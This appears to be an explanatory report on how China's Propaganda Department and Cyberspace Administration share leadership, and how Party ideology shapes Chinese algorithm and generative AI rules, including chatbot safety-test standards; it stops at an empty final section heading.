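# The Chinese Communist Party's Propaganda Department and the Cyberspace Administration of China: shared leadership and its effect on internet and AI rules

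## What are the two bodies, and how did the CAC grow out of the propaganda system?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's national regulator of online content, data and public-facing artificial intelligence services. The Central Propaganda Department directs ideology, the media and publishing for the Chinese Communist Party. The CAC began in 2011 as an office within the propaganda system. In 2014 the Party leadership moved it under another Party body, chaired by general secretary Xi Jinping, and it has been formally separate from the Propaganda Department ever since. But the CAC's director is still also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. Zhuang Rongwen held both posts on 1 December 2026.

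The Propaganda Department belongs to the Party's Central Committee, the leading body between Party congresses. Lingua Sinica, a website on Chinese media, describes its work as spreading ideology, controlling the media and coordinating propaganda at home and abroad. The Department issues "guidance" to newspapers, magazines, online outlets, broadcasters, publishers and film companies to keep their output in line with Party policy. It also works with the propaganda offices of local Party committees down to the county level. Its head oversees all media organs and supervises the whole propaganda system from day to day, according to the Hoover Institution's *Chinese Influence Operations Bureaucracy*. The official English name has been "Publicity Department" since the early 1990s, which Lingua Sinica reads as an attempt to play down how political the work is.

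The CAC acts more like a conventional regulator than the Department does. It writes rules, licenses online news services, orders apps removed from app stores and fines companies. Since 2017 it has issued departmental rules, which are legally binding but rank below laws and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. It also meets foreign governments to discuss privacy and data, according to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a study from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The two bodies' remits overlap in online news, where the Department gives guidance to outlets that the CAC licenses and can punish.

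### Party bodies, state bodies and shared names

China has parallel state and Party hierarchies. The premier heads the State Council and its ministries. The Party's Central Committee has its own departments, commissions and offices, which rank above the state. The law on the State Council's organisation, which the legislature revised in March 2024, explicitly requires the council to uphold the Party's leadership and "resolutely implement the Party Central Committee's decisions and plans". In *NPC 2024*, an annotated translation of the law, Changhao (2024) considers the clause more symbolic than practical, because the Party already dominated the council. Every Chinese regulator therefore answers to the Party in some way, but regulators differ in which Party body instructs them and how directly.

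In some fields the Party and state hierarchies share a single organisation. NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows China's legislature, distinguishes two arrangements. Under "one institution with two names" (literally "two nameplates"), one organisation uses a Party name for some purposes and a state name for others. NPC Observer classes such an organisation as a Party body because official documents always list it among Party institutions. In the other arrangement, a Party department has absorbed a state agency and performs its functions, and the agency exists only in name.

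The CAC is one institution with two names. Its Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (the Commission Office), and the Commission it serves is the Party body that sets internet policy. According to DigiChina's study, the website alternates between two banners, one with the hammer and sickle and the Commission Office's name, the other with the State Council's logo and the CAC's name. Notices give the same address for both. The CAC usually uses its state name to issue fines and orders and to deal with foreign partners, but where the two names appear together, the Party name comes first.

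NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) describes the CAC as the "same as" the Commission Office. The Propaganda Department has different state names and performs the functions of the State Council Information Office, which handles government press work, and the National Press and Publication Administration. On paper, then, the CAC is not a branch of the Propaganda Department. Both are directly under the Central Committee, though this was not the case at first.

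### 2011: an office within external propaganda

The CAC was first housed in the State Council Information Office, which was also a state name for a Party body. Sinopsis' *Xi's centralisation of external propaganda*, a reconstruction from Chinese official sources, traces the name to 1991, when the Party was rebuilding its propaganda work after the Tiananmen crackdown. From 1993 the Party body was the Central Committee's External Propaganda Office. It held press conferences, published white papers, oversaw foreign-language publications and guided online news. By the end of the 2000s, two of its bureaus, the Fifth and the Ninth, handled the internet.

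The Propaganda Department led the External Propaganda Office, and one of the Department's deputy heads ran that office except for a few years around 2000. Giving the CAC's director a second post in the Propaganda Department therefore continued a practice older than the CAC, and was not necessarily an arrangement designed for the internet.

In May 2011 the State Council's General Office announced the State Internet Information Office. According to *China sets up State Internet information office* (2011), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the new office would direct and supervise the management of online content, approve online news businesses, and investigate and punish websites that broke the law. It would also guide the growth of online games, video and publishing, promote the major news websites, and manage the government's online publicity. Through the telecom companies, it would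 oversee the registration of domain names and the distribution of IP addresses.

Its director, Wang Chen, already headed the State Council Information Office. In the Party, he headed the External Propaganda Office and was a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. One of his deputies at the Information Office also became a deputy at the new body. Two other deputies remained vice ministers, one of industry and information technology and the other of public security.

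Time reported that month that it was unclear whether the State Internet Information Office had new duties or merely brought existing agencies together. Sinopsis' later findings suggest that it began as one more name for the External Propaganda Office, with little new organisation behind it, but soon acquired full-time staff. At this stage, an ordinary chain of command ran from the Propaganda Department through the External Propaganda Office to the people who managed the internet.

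### 2014: the internet leaves, the rest is absorbed

Responsibility for the internet remained divided after the new office was created. Some 15 Party and state authorities had shared it, according to *Information control 2.0* (Alsabah 2016), a study for the Berlin research institute MERICS, and Xi compared the result to a sea ruled by nine dragons. He responded with a "leading group", a task force of senior officials who coordinate policy across ministries. The Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatization first met in February 2014. ("Informatization" is the Party's word for the spread of digital technology through the economy and government.) Xi chaired the group, and his deputies were the premier, Li Keqiang, and Liu Yunshan, a veteran of the propaganda system. The State Internet Information Office became the group's office.

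In March 2014 the Central Committee abolished the External Propaganda Office and merged everything except its internet work into the Propaganda Department, which has used the name State Council Information Office ever since. The Party did not announce the change at the time. Sinopsis reconstructed it from an official history of Party organs, a company prospectus and officials' biographies, and found that much foreign writing still described the old arrangement years later.

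A third step came in August, on the state side. The State Council's one-sentence *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014) put the "re-established" office in charge of internet content nationwide and of enforcing the rules on it. The office kept its Chinese name, which means State Internet Information Office, but its English name changed to Cyberspace Administration of China. Partly because of this continuity, accounts variously date the CAC's founding to 2011, 2013 or 2014.

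For the Propaganda Department, the split was a loss of formal control. Its head at the time, Liu Qibao, was one of 22 members of the leading group, alongside the governor of the central bank and the chief of the military's joint staff. Alsabah observes that the CAC's director now reported to Xi instead of the head of the State Council Information Office. But the director was still a senior propaganda official, and Sinopsis even calls the result an office led by the Propaganda Department under a body chaired by Xi. In Sinopsis' view, the likely reason for that extra layer was that internet policy involved security and other agencies over which propaganda officials had no authority.

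The CAC also took staff and working methods from the propaganda system. In 2016, Alsabah found from its job advertisements that it mainly wanted people with at least two years' experience in propaganda work. Experienced propaganda officials also ran its provincial and city branches. One of its main tools was a set of rules under which officials summon a platform's representatives and confront them with their "errors". This followed the way the Propaganda Department had long dealt with offending newspapers. Alsabah also identified nine internal offices from state media reports, including ones for internet commentary and for spreading online news. Their names suggest propaganda and censorship work, but he had little other information about them, so the advertisements and summonses are better evidence.

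Some changes went against this. The industry ministry transferred two of its internet-related bureaus to the CAC in 2014, and in 2015 several CAC officials who had come from the old Fifth Bureau, including a deputy director, left for other posts. Yet the CAC's remit remained narrow. In 2016 the industry ministry still controlled information technology policy, and the Ministry of Public Security still handled cybercrime. Alsabah found that the CAC did little on artificial intelligence beyond posting reports on its website.

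### 2018: a permanent commission

Leading groups are often temporary, and this one met irregularly. Its office was short of resources and faced repeated resistance from ministries unwilling to give up their share of internet policy. In March 2018, the CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* turned the group and three other leading groups into commissions. DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*, published the following week, predicted that the new Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and its office would be more permanent, better funded, and less dependent on staff borrowed from ministries. It also predicted that the CAC would still lack absolute power and that mandates would continue to overlap.

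The plan also moved the National Computer Network and Information Security Management Center from the industry ministry to the Commission Office. The center develops tools for the "Great Firewall" that filters China's internet traffic, so an institution with roots in press work now ran part of the technical side of censorship.

Under the same plan, the Propaganda Department took over regulation of the press, publishing, copyright and film from a state agency that the reform broke up. The department also gained two more state names, the National Press and Publication Administration and the China Film Administration. The leadership could easily have returned responsibility for the internet to the department as well, but left it with the Commission Office, which suggests that the separation of 2014 was a settled choice. The CAC's wider work on security and the digital economy would have fitted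 badly into a department for ideology.

On 22 March 2018, one day after the plan became public, the State Council issued a notice setting out its own new structure. The notice listed the State Council's component bodies with bullets, but the CAC appeared without one under the heading for administrative offices. A remark added that the CAC and the Commission Office were one institution with two names, which belonged in the series of bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. DigiChina's 2022 study examined this layout and concluded that the CAC does not appear to be formally an administrative agency, even when it exercises state powers.

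Little changed in practice that week, since the CAC had already been the office of a Party group for four years, but the notice put its position in writing. The CAC and the Propaganda Department remained separate organisations under the Central Committee, as they had been since the 2014 split, linked by an official who held a post in each. Zhuang, who became CAC director that summer, has also held both posts.

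### Powers beyond content

The authority that the State Council gave the CAC in 2014 covered online content and nothing else. The national legislature then added to it in three laws. As passed, they gave the CAC these tasks:

- **Cybersecurity Law (2016):** to plan and coordinate cybersecurity work across the agencies involved, including standards and certification for critical network equipment, and security reviews, among them reviews of personal and important data leaving the country.
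- **Data Security Law (2021):** to coordinate the security of online data and, with State Council departments, to regulate the export of important data.
- **Personal Information Protection Law (2021):** to plan, coordinate and supervise the protection of personal information, including its transfer abroad.

The case of DiDi, a ride-hailing company, shows that the CAC's powers extend well beyond propaganda, because it had nothing to do with what anyone had published. In July 2021, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion on the New York stock market, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company. It soon ordered Chinese app stores to remove DiDi's apps for illegally collecting personal information, and a year later it fined the company US$1.2 billion for violating the three laws. DigiChina notes that it was unclear whether the CAC had the legal authority to review a foreign share listing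 when the review began. About a week later, the agency drafted the rule that gave it this authority.

The mandate has limits. Much of what the laws confer is a duty to coordinate, and other ministries keep their own powers. In 2023 the government created a separate National Data Administration under the state planning agency. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of the proposal describes data and digital development duties being transferred to it.

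The CAC's authority to make rules is also less clear than the number of rules it issues would suggest. The State Council's charts list it as an "administrative office", a category that, under regulations from 1997, exists only to assist the premier and has no independent administrative functions. NPC Observer notes that this no longer describes the CAC, which issues and enforces rules. In 2022, DigiChina still considered the CAC's direct rulemaking powers unclear, apart from online content and data exports. The CAC's interim measures on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), cited all three laws as their basis, and six other state agencies also signed them. The 2024 revision of the State Council's organic law allows "bodies prescribed by law" to make departmental rules, which could include the CAC, though the phrase doesn't name it.

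## Who has led both bodies, and to whom does the CAC answer?

Four men have run the CAC since 2011. All four have also been deputy heads of the Propaganda Department, but they did not always start and leave the two posts at the same time. For Xu Lin and Zhuang Rongwen, the table uses the dates the Party announced their appointments. The State Council appointed them to the state post some weeks later.

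| Director | At the CAC | Deputy head of the Propaganda Department | Earlier career | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Chen | May 2011 to 2013 | Already in post in May 2011 | Head of the State Council Information Office | Secretary-general and a vice-chairman of the national legislature's standing committee |
| Lu Wei | Spring 2013 to June 2016 | May 2014 to 2016 or 2017 | Xinhua executive, then vice-mayor and propaganda chief of Beijing | None; in prison from 2019 |
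| Xu Lin | June 2016 to July 2018 | From 2016 | Local government in Shanghai, then the city's propaganda chief | Head of the State Council Information Office |
| Zhuang Rongwen | Since July 2018 | Since April 2018 | Government posts in Fujian, overseas Chinese affairs, deputy director of the CAC | Still in office |

### The four directors

Wang ran the new internet office while keeping his posts in the propaganda system. He then moved to the legislature and later joined the Politburo, according to China Vitae, an online database of Chinese officials. None of his successors has joined the Politburo.

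China Vitae lists Lu as a vice-president of Xinhua, the state news agency, from 2004 to 2011 and then as a vice-mayor of Beijing, where he also headed the city's propaganda department. He took over the internet office in 2013 but became a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department only in May 2014. The Party had already separated the two bodies by then, so the shared leadership looks deliberate, even if it followed earlier practice.

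DW's *China's new internet chief to keep tight grip on web* (2016) reported that China was writing its controls on online speech into a series of security laws during Lu's tenure. Lu lost the leadership of the CAC in June 2016 but kept his propaganda post. Xinhua announced the change without giving a reason, according to Hong Kong Free Press, and named only the Party office that he was leaving. *China cyber czar's move gives policy cues* (2016), a political risk briefing from that July, described promotion as more likely than demotion and said he might reach the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, in 2022.

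In November 2017 the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's anti-corruption body, announced that it was investigating Lu, whom it called a former deputy head of the Propaganda Department. The Party expelled him in February 2018. The commission accused him of abusing his power, deceiving the top leadership and extreme disloyalty. He pleaded guilty to taking bribes of about 32 million yuan, and in March 2019 a court in Ningbo sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

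Xu worked in agriculture and civil affairs in Shanghai, spent three years in Tibet, and ran the Pudong district before becoming Shanghai's propaganda chief in 2013. He joined the CAC as a deputy director in June 2015. Hong Kong Free Press noted that Xu had worked under Xi for several months in 2007, when Xi was Shanghai's Party secretary, and was rumoured to be a trusted associate. Xu then moved to the State Council Information Office (one of the names the Propaganda Department uses as a state body) and later to the broadcasting regulator, before becoming Party leader of Guizhou province in December 2022.

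Zhuang, the current director, built his early career outside propaganda work. *New head for cyberspace watchdog* (Cao, 2018) described him as a senior engineer who started in Fujian and later worked in the State Council's Overseas Chinese Affairs Office. He became a deputy director of the CAC in August 2015. In April 2018 he moved to the Propaganda Department as a deputy head and took charge of the press and publishing regulator, which the department had just absorbed. The Party put him in charge of the Commission Office on 31 July, so for more than three months he was a deputy propaganda head while Xu still ran the CAC.

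The two posts can be held separately. Lu directed the internet office for a year without the propaganda post and then held the propaganda post without the CAC. Zhuang held the propaganda post before he took over the CAC. But since May 2014, every CAC director has also been a deputy propaganda head while in office. The leadership seems to want whoever runs the CAC to hold a post in the department, and Zhuang's career suggests that this applies even to someone with little background in propaganda.

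### Two superiors

In the Propaganda Department, Zhuang has reported to its head, first Huang Kunming and now Li Shulei. As director of the Commission Office, he reports to the Commission's chair, who outranks Li. On paper, Li can instruct Zhuang on the department's business but has no direct authority over the CAC. Because Zhuang takes instructions from both, outsiders can't easily tell how well this distinction holds in practice. DigiChina found in 2022 that the CAC had never even explained how it and the Commission make decisions together.

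The State Council confirms choices of CAC leaders that the Party has already made. In both 2016 and 2018, the Party named the new director of its own office before the State Council appointed that person to the CAC. DigiChina found the same sequence for the deputy directors it checked.

Official texts also list Zhuang's titles in a fixed order: deputy head of the Propaganda Department, director of the Commission Office, director of the CAC. The Beijing Municipal Government's *First Global Digital Economy Conference Kicks off in Beijing* (2021) used this order, and the CAC still used it on 1 December 2026. The propaganda post therefore seems to rank highest in protocol, though it may not necessarily take up most of his time or be the source of most of his instructions. Reports in English often shorten the list. When Zhuang spoke at a reception in December 2025, China Daily (2025) called him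 head of the CAC and chair of the World Internet Conference, and left out his propaganda post.

### Who chairs the Commission?

Xi chaired the Commission when the Party created it in March 2018. The official report of a national cybersecurity conference that April lists the post among his titles. According to DigiChina, his deputies at the time were Premier Li Keqiang and Wang Huning, the Standing Committee member responsible for ideology. The US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021) still named Xi as chair.

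Cai Qi has probably replaced him, though the evidence comes from unnamed officials. In March 2024, the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say* cited three official sources who said Xi had appointed Cai. One of them dated the change to the first half of 2023. Cai ranks fifth in the Party and directs its general office, so the press often calls him Xi's chief of staff. *Xi Jinping's 'chief of staff' Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm* (Ma, 2026) reported that he had also taken over the Party's main training school.

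The Party had not announced the change when the Post published its story. It usually reveals such appointments by giving officials' titles in its reports of meetings, but according to the Post it had not done so for the cyberspace commission or for a new commission on science and technology. Reference works that now list Cai as chair rely on the Post's story.

Official reports from July 2023 fit that story without confirming it. Cai was the most senior official present at that month's national conference on cybersecurity, where he gave a speech. But Xinhua's Chinese report identified him only as a member of the Standing Committee and of the Party's secretariat. Both that report and Xinhua's *Xi stresses advancing high-quality development of internet and information technology sector* (2023) gave Xi, who had sent written instructions, his usual three titles as head of the Party, the state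 and the military. They left out his Commission title, which the 2018 report had included. This is weak evidence of a handover, because Xi did not attend and Chinese media often introduce him with just those three titles. The Post also wrongly described Cai reading out Xi's instructions. According to Xinhua, Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, read them out. This error has little bearing on what the three officials told the paper.

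If Cai does chair the Commission, a single Standing Committee member would oversee both the Propaganda Department and the CAC, and Zhuang's two lines of authority would meet at a lower level than the formal structure suggests. The two bodies would have a common superior even without Zhuang's second post. One of the Post's sources called Cai the "natural choice" because propaganda was already part of his portfolio, and said most of the Commission's work is spreading the Party's messages online. According to the Post, Cai still answers to Xi and keeps him informed of the Commission's decisions.

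The Commission is even less visible than its office. By August 2022, DigiChina had found no report of a full meeting. That June the CAC had published about 30 names from a meeting of the Commission and another Party body, but did not indicate who belonged to which. Yet the Commission has power over companies, because under the rules on cybersecurity reviews it leads the process and has a role in final approval.

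### The deputy directors

Officials below Zhuang appear to have no formal link to the Propaganda Department. The CAC's notice of a meeting on 5 November 2026 lists two deputy directors, Li Changxi and Zhang Yongjun, with matching titles in the Commission Office and the CAC but no propaganda title.

At the end of 2025 the four deputies were Niu Yibing, Wang Jingtao, Yang Jianwen and Li. On 20 September 2026 the State Council appointed Zhang and removed Niu, as Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) reported. The Chinese notice, Xinhua's *国务院任免国家工作人员（2026年9月20日）* (2026), lists no other change at the CAC. Niu was the last remaining of the three deputies DigiChina named in 2022, so Zhuang has outlasted all three. Another of them, Cao Shumin, left in 2023 to head the broadcasting regulator.

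Earlier deputies came from several kinds of work:

- **Propaganda and media.** Qian Xiaoqian, a deputy from 2011, had spent two decades in the Propaganda Department, where he headed a bureau from 1991 to 2004, according to China Vitae. Niu was a journalist and senior editor, according to the online biography *Niu Yibing*.
- **Technical work.** A deputy who served from 2012 to 2017 had worked in telecoms administration since 1983. China Vitae also lists the same official as director, from 2006 to 2008, of the national centre that responds to computer security emergencies.
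- **Policing.** Zhang Xinfeng, one of the first deputies in 2011, was at the same time a vice-minister of public security, as China Vitae records.

The CAC's leadership has thus included technical expertise almost from the start, even though propaganda officials held the top post for its first seven years. Niu was a career journalist, but the notices of Zhang Yongjun's appointment give only his new post, so they don't show whether Niu's departure marked a shift from propaganda to technical staff. Zhang had a political role at the November meeting. He chaired it and presented the plan for teaching the decisions of the Central Committee's latest plenum to officials across the CAC's national network.

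### The discipline inspectors

The attendance list for that meeting shows another tie between the two bodies. It includes a senior member of the inspection team that the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection and its state counterpart keep in the Propaganda Department. These teams investigate corruption and breaches of Party discipline, and one team can cover several organisations.

The notice lists the team as attending but does not describe its responsibilities, so it does not establish that the team formally supervises the CAC. The meeting's subject may also explain the invitation, because the plenum had dealt with strict discipline within the Party. Still, the organisers invited the Propaganda Department's inspectors, and the notice mentions no separate team for the CAC, so the same inspectors most likely cover both. If so, the two bodies share a supervisor as well as a senior official,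 though that supervisor would answer to the Party's discipline authorities and not to the head of the Propaganda Department.

### What Party status means for companies

Companies regulated by the CAC have fewer ways to hold it to account than they would an ordinary ministry. DigiChina's 2022 study compared the CAC's disclosures with those that Chinese administrative agencies normally make and found several gaps. The CAC had not published the document setting out its duties, internal structure and staffing, and its website offered little more than short biographies of the director and his deputies. It had not released its budget and accounts, although even many Party organisations release theirs. It also did not publish the annual report on open government that State Council regulations require of administrative agencies, although Niu sat on the national leading group for open government.

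Party status does not fully explain this secrecy. The Supreme People's Court held in 2018 that information produced by Party organisations generally falls outside the disclosure rules. But after that year's reorganisation, the State Council instructed the Propaganda Department that, in principle, bodies performing state functions under their own names count as administrative organs and must disclose the information they produce in that role. Some merged bodies, including the state secrets administration and at least one local branch of the CAC, publish disclosure reports, so the central CAC could presumably do the same.

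In DiDi's case, for example, the CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds and never explained why it had opened the review. The review took more than a year, although the rules in force when it began allowed 45 days, or about three and a half months in contested cases. The CAC opened reviews of two other companies shortly after DiDi's and announced nothing when these apparently ended. The companies issued brief statements saying they had corrected security problems, without specifying them. Other firms could learn almost nothing from these cases about how to avoid the same treatment.

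It was also unclear how to appeal a CAC decision. DigiChina found that the CAC's website offered only a channel for reporting breaches of Party discipline and a mailbox for writing to the director. The CAC's enforcement rules for online content did allow a company to contest a penalty in court or through administrative reconsideration, in which a government body re-examines the decision. But a company that objects to the result of a security assessment for sending data abroad can only ask the CAC to repeat the assessment, and the second result is final.

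DigiChina found no lawsuit against the central CAC, and the few local cases give no consistent answer on whether a branch can be sued. In 2019 a court held that the Harbin branch was not an administrative organ that could be sued. In 2020 the Shanghai branch was the defendant in a case about access to information, apparently without disputing that it could be sued. The court dismissed that case because the information was exempt from disclosure. Because the two local rulings addressed different questions, they do not settle whether a company could sue the central CAC.

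In 2023, after DigiChina's study, the CAC replaced its enforcement rules with a broader set that also covers data and cybersecurity cases, making the penalty procedures for those cases clearer. The new rules do not require the CAC to publish a charter or a budget. In his article of 1 December 2026, Zhuang called for more internet legislation and tougher enforcement, but he proposed nothing on disclosure or appeals.

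## How do the Party's ideological priorities reach AI rules?

For most of its time in power, the Party could decide which news stories Chinese media featured and hold an editor responsible when it disliked the choice. By 2016, a popular app was using an algorithm to choose stories instead. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Sheehan (2024) traces the first of China's AI rules to the Party's reaction to this change. Later rules address the same concern in chatbots and AI companions.

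### From newspaper criticism to penalties

The app was Toutiao ("Headlines"), made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. It chose stories based on each reader's interests. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that the company should not try to teach its users values and that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, replied on 23 December with an editorial that did not name Toutiao but argued that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms.

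In September 2017 the newspaper's website criticized recommendation algorithms in articles on three consecutive days. The first argued that algorithms must not decide content. The second warned of an "information cocoon" in which readers never see other views. The third dealt with copyright and ended by calling on the government to improve its regulations.

In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned the managers of Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, and reprimanded them for spreading vulgar content and running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its social news channel with one called "New Era", after one of Xi's slogans. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised and promised to bring the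 algorithms into line with national values.

Toutiao had other problems that gave regulators reason to act, including near-pornographic content and misleading medical advertisements, but Sheehan considers the algorithm's power over what people read the main reason. He treats the articles as a signal that regulators could pick up. The Propaganda Department guides state media, so it may well have been behind the articles, but he cites no order from it.

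The CAC first turned the complaint into a general rule in December 2019. In its provisions on the "online information content ecosystem", it sorted content into encouraged, discouraged and banned, and told platforms to use personalisation to promote the encouraged kind. A year later the Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the subjects for new internet law. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting both onto that list, so the regulator helped shape the priority it later carried out.

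### The joint opinions of September 2021

The Propaganda Department's name appears on two documents about algorithms from the summer and autumn of 2021. The first, issued with other agencies, was a set of guidelines on arts criticism. According to Caixin's *Algorithms in the Crosshairs as Authorities Issue New Commentary Guidelines* (2021), published on 5 August, the agencies wanted "comprehensive governance" of algorithmic recommendations to stop "erroneous content" from spreading. Caixin could not tell what this would mean for the platforms.

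The second, a set of guiding opinions on algorithms that nine bodies issued on 17 September, was more specific. DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) provides the original and a translation. Both versions list the Central Propaganda Department second, after the CAC and ahead of seven ministries and agencies. The notice was also addressed to the propaganda departments of provincial Party committees.

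The opinions set out a programme for about three years and contain no penalties. Companies were to uphold core socialist values and keep to the correct "political direction, public opinion orientation, and value orientation" when they used algorithms. The CAC, together with the propaganda authorities and the other departments, was to assess the ideological risks of algorithms as well as the social and ethical ones, and to set up a filing system.

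This is direct evidence that the Propaganda Department took part in algorithm policy, but the CAC had already published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms on 27 August, three weeks earlier and under its name alone. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) lists five main changes between that draft and the final version, and none of them adds an ideological requirement. The joint opinions therefore probably endorsed a policy that the CAC had already written down. The department may have commented on the draft before August, but no published document shows that it did.

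### The binding rules and who signed them

The Propaganda Department signed the guiding opinions but none of the AI rules that followed.

| Document | Issued | In force | Ideological clause | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding opinions on algorithms | September 2021 | Not a binding rule | Core socialist values; correct political direction, public opinion orientation and value orientation | CAC, **Propaganda Department**, seven ministries and agencies |
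| Recommendation rules | December 2021 | March 2022 | Core socialist values; "mainstream value orientations"; "positive energy" | CAC, industry ministry, public security ministry, market regulator |
| Deep synthesis rules | November 2022 | January 2023 | Correct political direction, public opinion orientation and values | CAC, industry ministry, public security ministry |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | July 2023 | August 2023 | Core socialist values, with a list of banned content | CAC, state planning agency, ministries of education, science, industry and public security, broadcasting regulator |
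| Labelling measures | March 2025 | September 2025 | None on values; AI-generated content must carry labels | CAC, industry ministry, public security ministry, broadcasting regulator |
| Human-like interaction rules | April 2026 | July 2026 | First article names national security and the public interest | CAC, state planning agency, industry ministry, public security ministry, market regulator |

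The Propaganda Department did not sign these rules, but that is weak evidence about its influence. Departmental rules are state documents, which a Party department would normally sign under a state name, though none of the Propaganda Department's state names appears on these rules either. Zhuang signed the recommendation rules only as director of the CAC, although he was also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department.

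The first article of the rules on recommendation algorithms lists promoting core socialist values as one of their purposes. Article 11, which comes closest to the old complaint about Toutiao, in effect requires platforms to have an editor again. They must provide for manual intervention and show content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows. Another article bars platforms from carrying news by outlets that the state has not approved.

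Other parts of the rules had different origins. In 2020 the magazine Renwu caused public outrage with an article on how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article had led to the clauses protecting workers. The ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices appeared only in the final version, and the market regulator probably asked for it.

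**Deep synthesis** is the Chinese rules' term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. The issue first drew wide attention in China in February 2019, when an internet user put one actress's face on another's in a television clip. The early debate was about privacy, copyright and the right to one's own likeness. The rules the CAC later drafted also covered "fake news" and harm to the nation's image. The CAC also came to use the milder term "deep synthesis", which Tencent's research institute had proposed in 2020, arguing that "deepfake" was a loaded word.

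The ideological clause in these rules repeats the three-part formula from the joint opinions of 2021. Zhuang had already used it in a 2018 essay. One part, correct "public opinion orientation" or "guidance", goes back to the press restrictions that followed the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. The repetition shows that the CAC writes AI rules in the language of press control. But these are stock phrases across the Party, so they don't show who put them into a particular text.

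Under the CAC's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI, generated content "must reflect" socialist core values. The final measures are softer on this and other points, and require providers and users to "adhere to" those values. According to *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026), the measures also ban content that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security, damages the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability. This list is easier to enforce than the values, and the technical standard for chatbots builds on it.

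### How a value becomes a pass mark

The standard is GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives its full text. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of core socialist values (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property (5)
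- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy (7)
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine (2)

The first group covers incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. It does not mention any of the twelve official values, which include patriotism, equality and honesty. Many other countries also restrict some of the content it covers. The political part is the first three items and how companies interpret them.

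A company has to build three banks of test questions and then sample from them.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers |
| Does the model refuse what it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does the model answer what it should answer? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

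The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. The company must update all three banks at least monthly. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with 200 or more for each of the eight risks concerning core socialist values, and must update it weekly. The company may not use a source for training data if more than 5% of the source's content is illegal or "unhealthy".

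The 90% mark applies to all 31 risks together, so core socialist values have no pass mark of their own. At the minimum, 400 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank are on those values, and a model that failed half of them and nothing else would still score 90%. The refusal test is stricter, because it draws only on the first two groups and allows mistakes on at most 5% of questions. But a company can't pass by having its model avoid politics altogether, because the questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

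Companies write the questions and the criteria for judging the answers themselves, so they have to decide what harms the national image. They have good reason to be cautious. Wang cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan or Xi, or repeated official positions.

The standard is formally voluntary, as the "T" in its number indicates, but it was written to support filing with the CAC. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file and submit a security assessment, and the standard describes how to carry one out. For algorithms, the recommendation rules require the provider to file within ten working days of launch and include a self-assessment. If the papers are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must then display.

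In his December 2026 essay, which the Cyberspace Administration of China republished on its website, Zhuang reported that more than 1,300 generative AI services had completed filing. He did not report how many had failed or withdrawn. Together, the services that completed filing had over 5 billion registered users, more than four times the number of people online in China, so the figure must count many people several times. CSET also questions how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter demands while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

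### Campaigns after filing

The CAC checks compliance later through campaigns, in which officials across the country look for the same problems at the same time. It announced one on algorithms in April 2022, a few weeks after the recommendation rules took effect. It addressed the notice, translated in DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022), to the cyberspace offices of provincial Party committees, so it was using the Party hierarchy to enforce a state rule.

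In November 2024, the CAC and the three other agencies that had signed the recommendation rules began another campaign, this time against "information cocoons", according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). The People's Daily articles had raised the same concern in 2017. The campaign also targeted manipulated lists of trending topics, as well as pressure on delivery workers and higher prices for loyal customers, which have little to do with ideology.

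### Labels and AI companions

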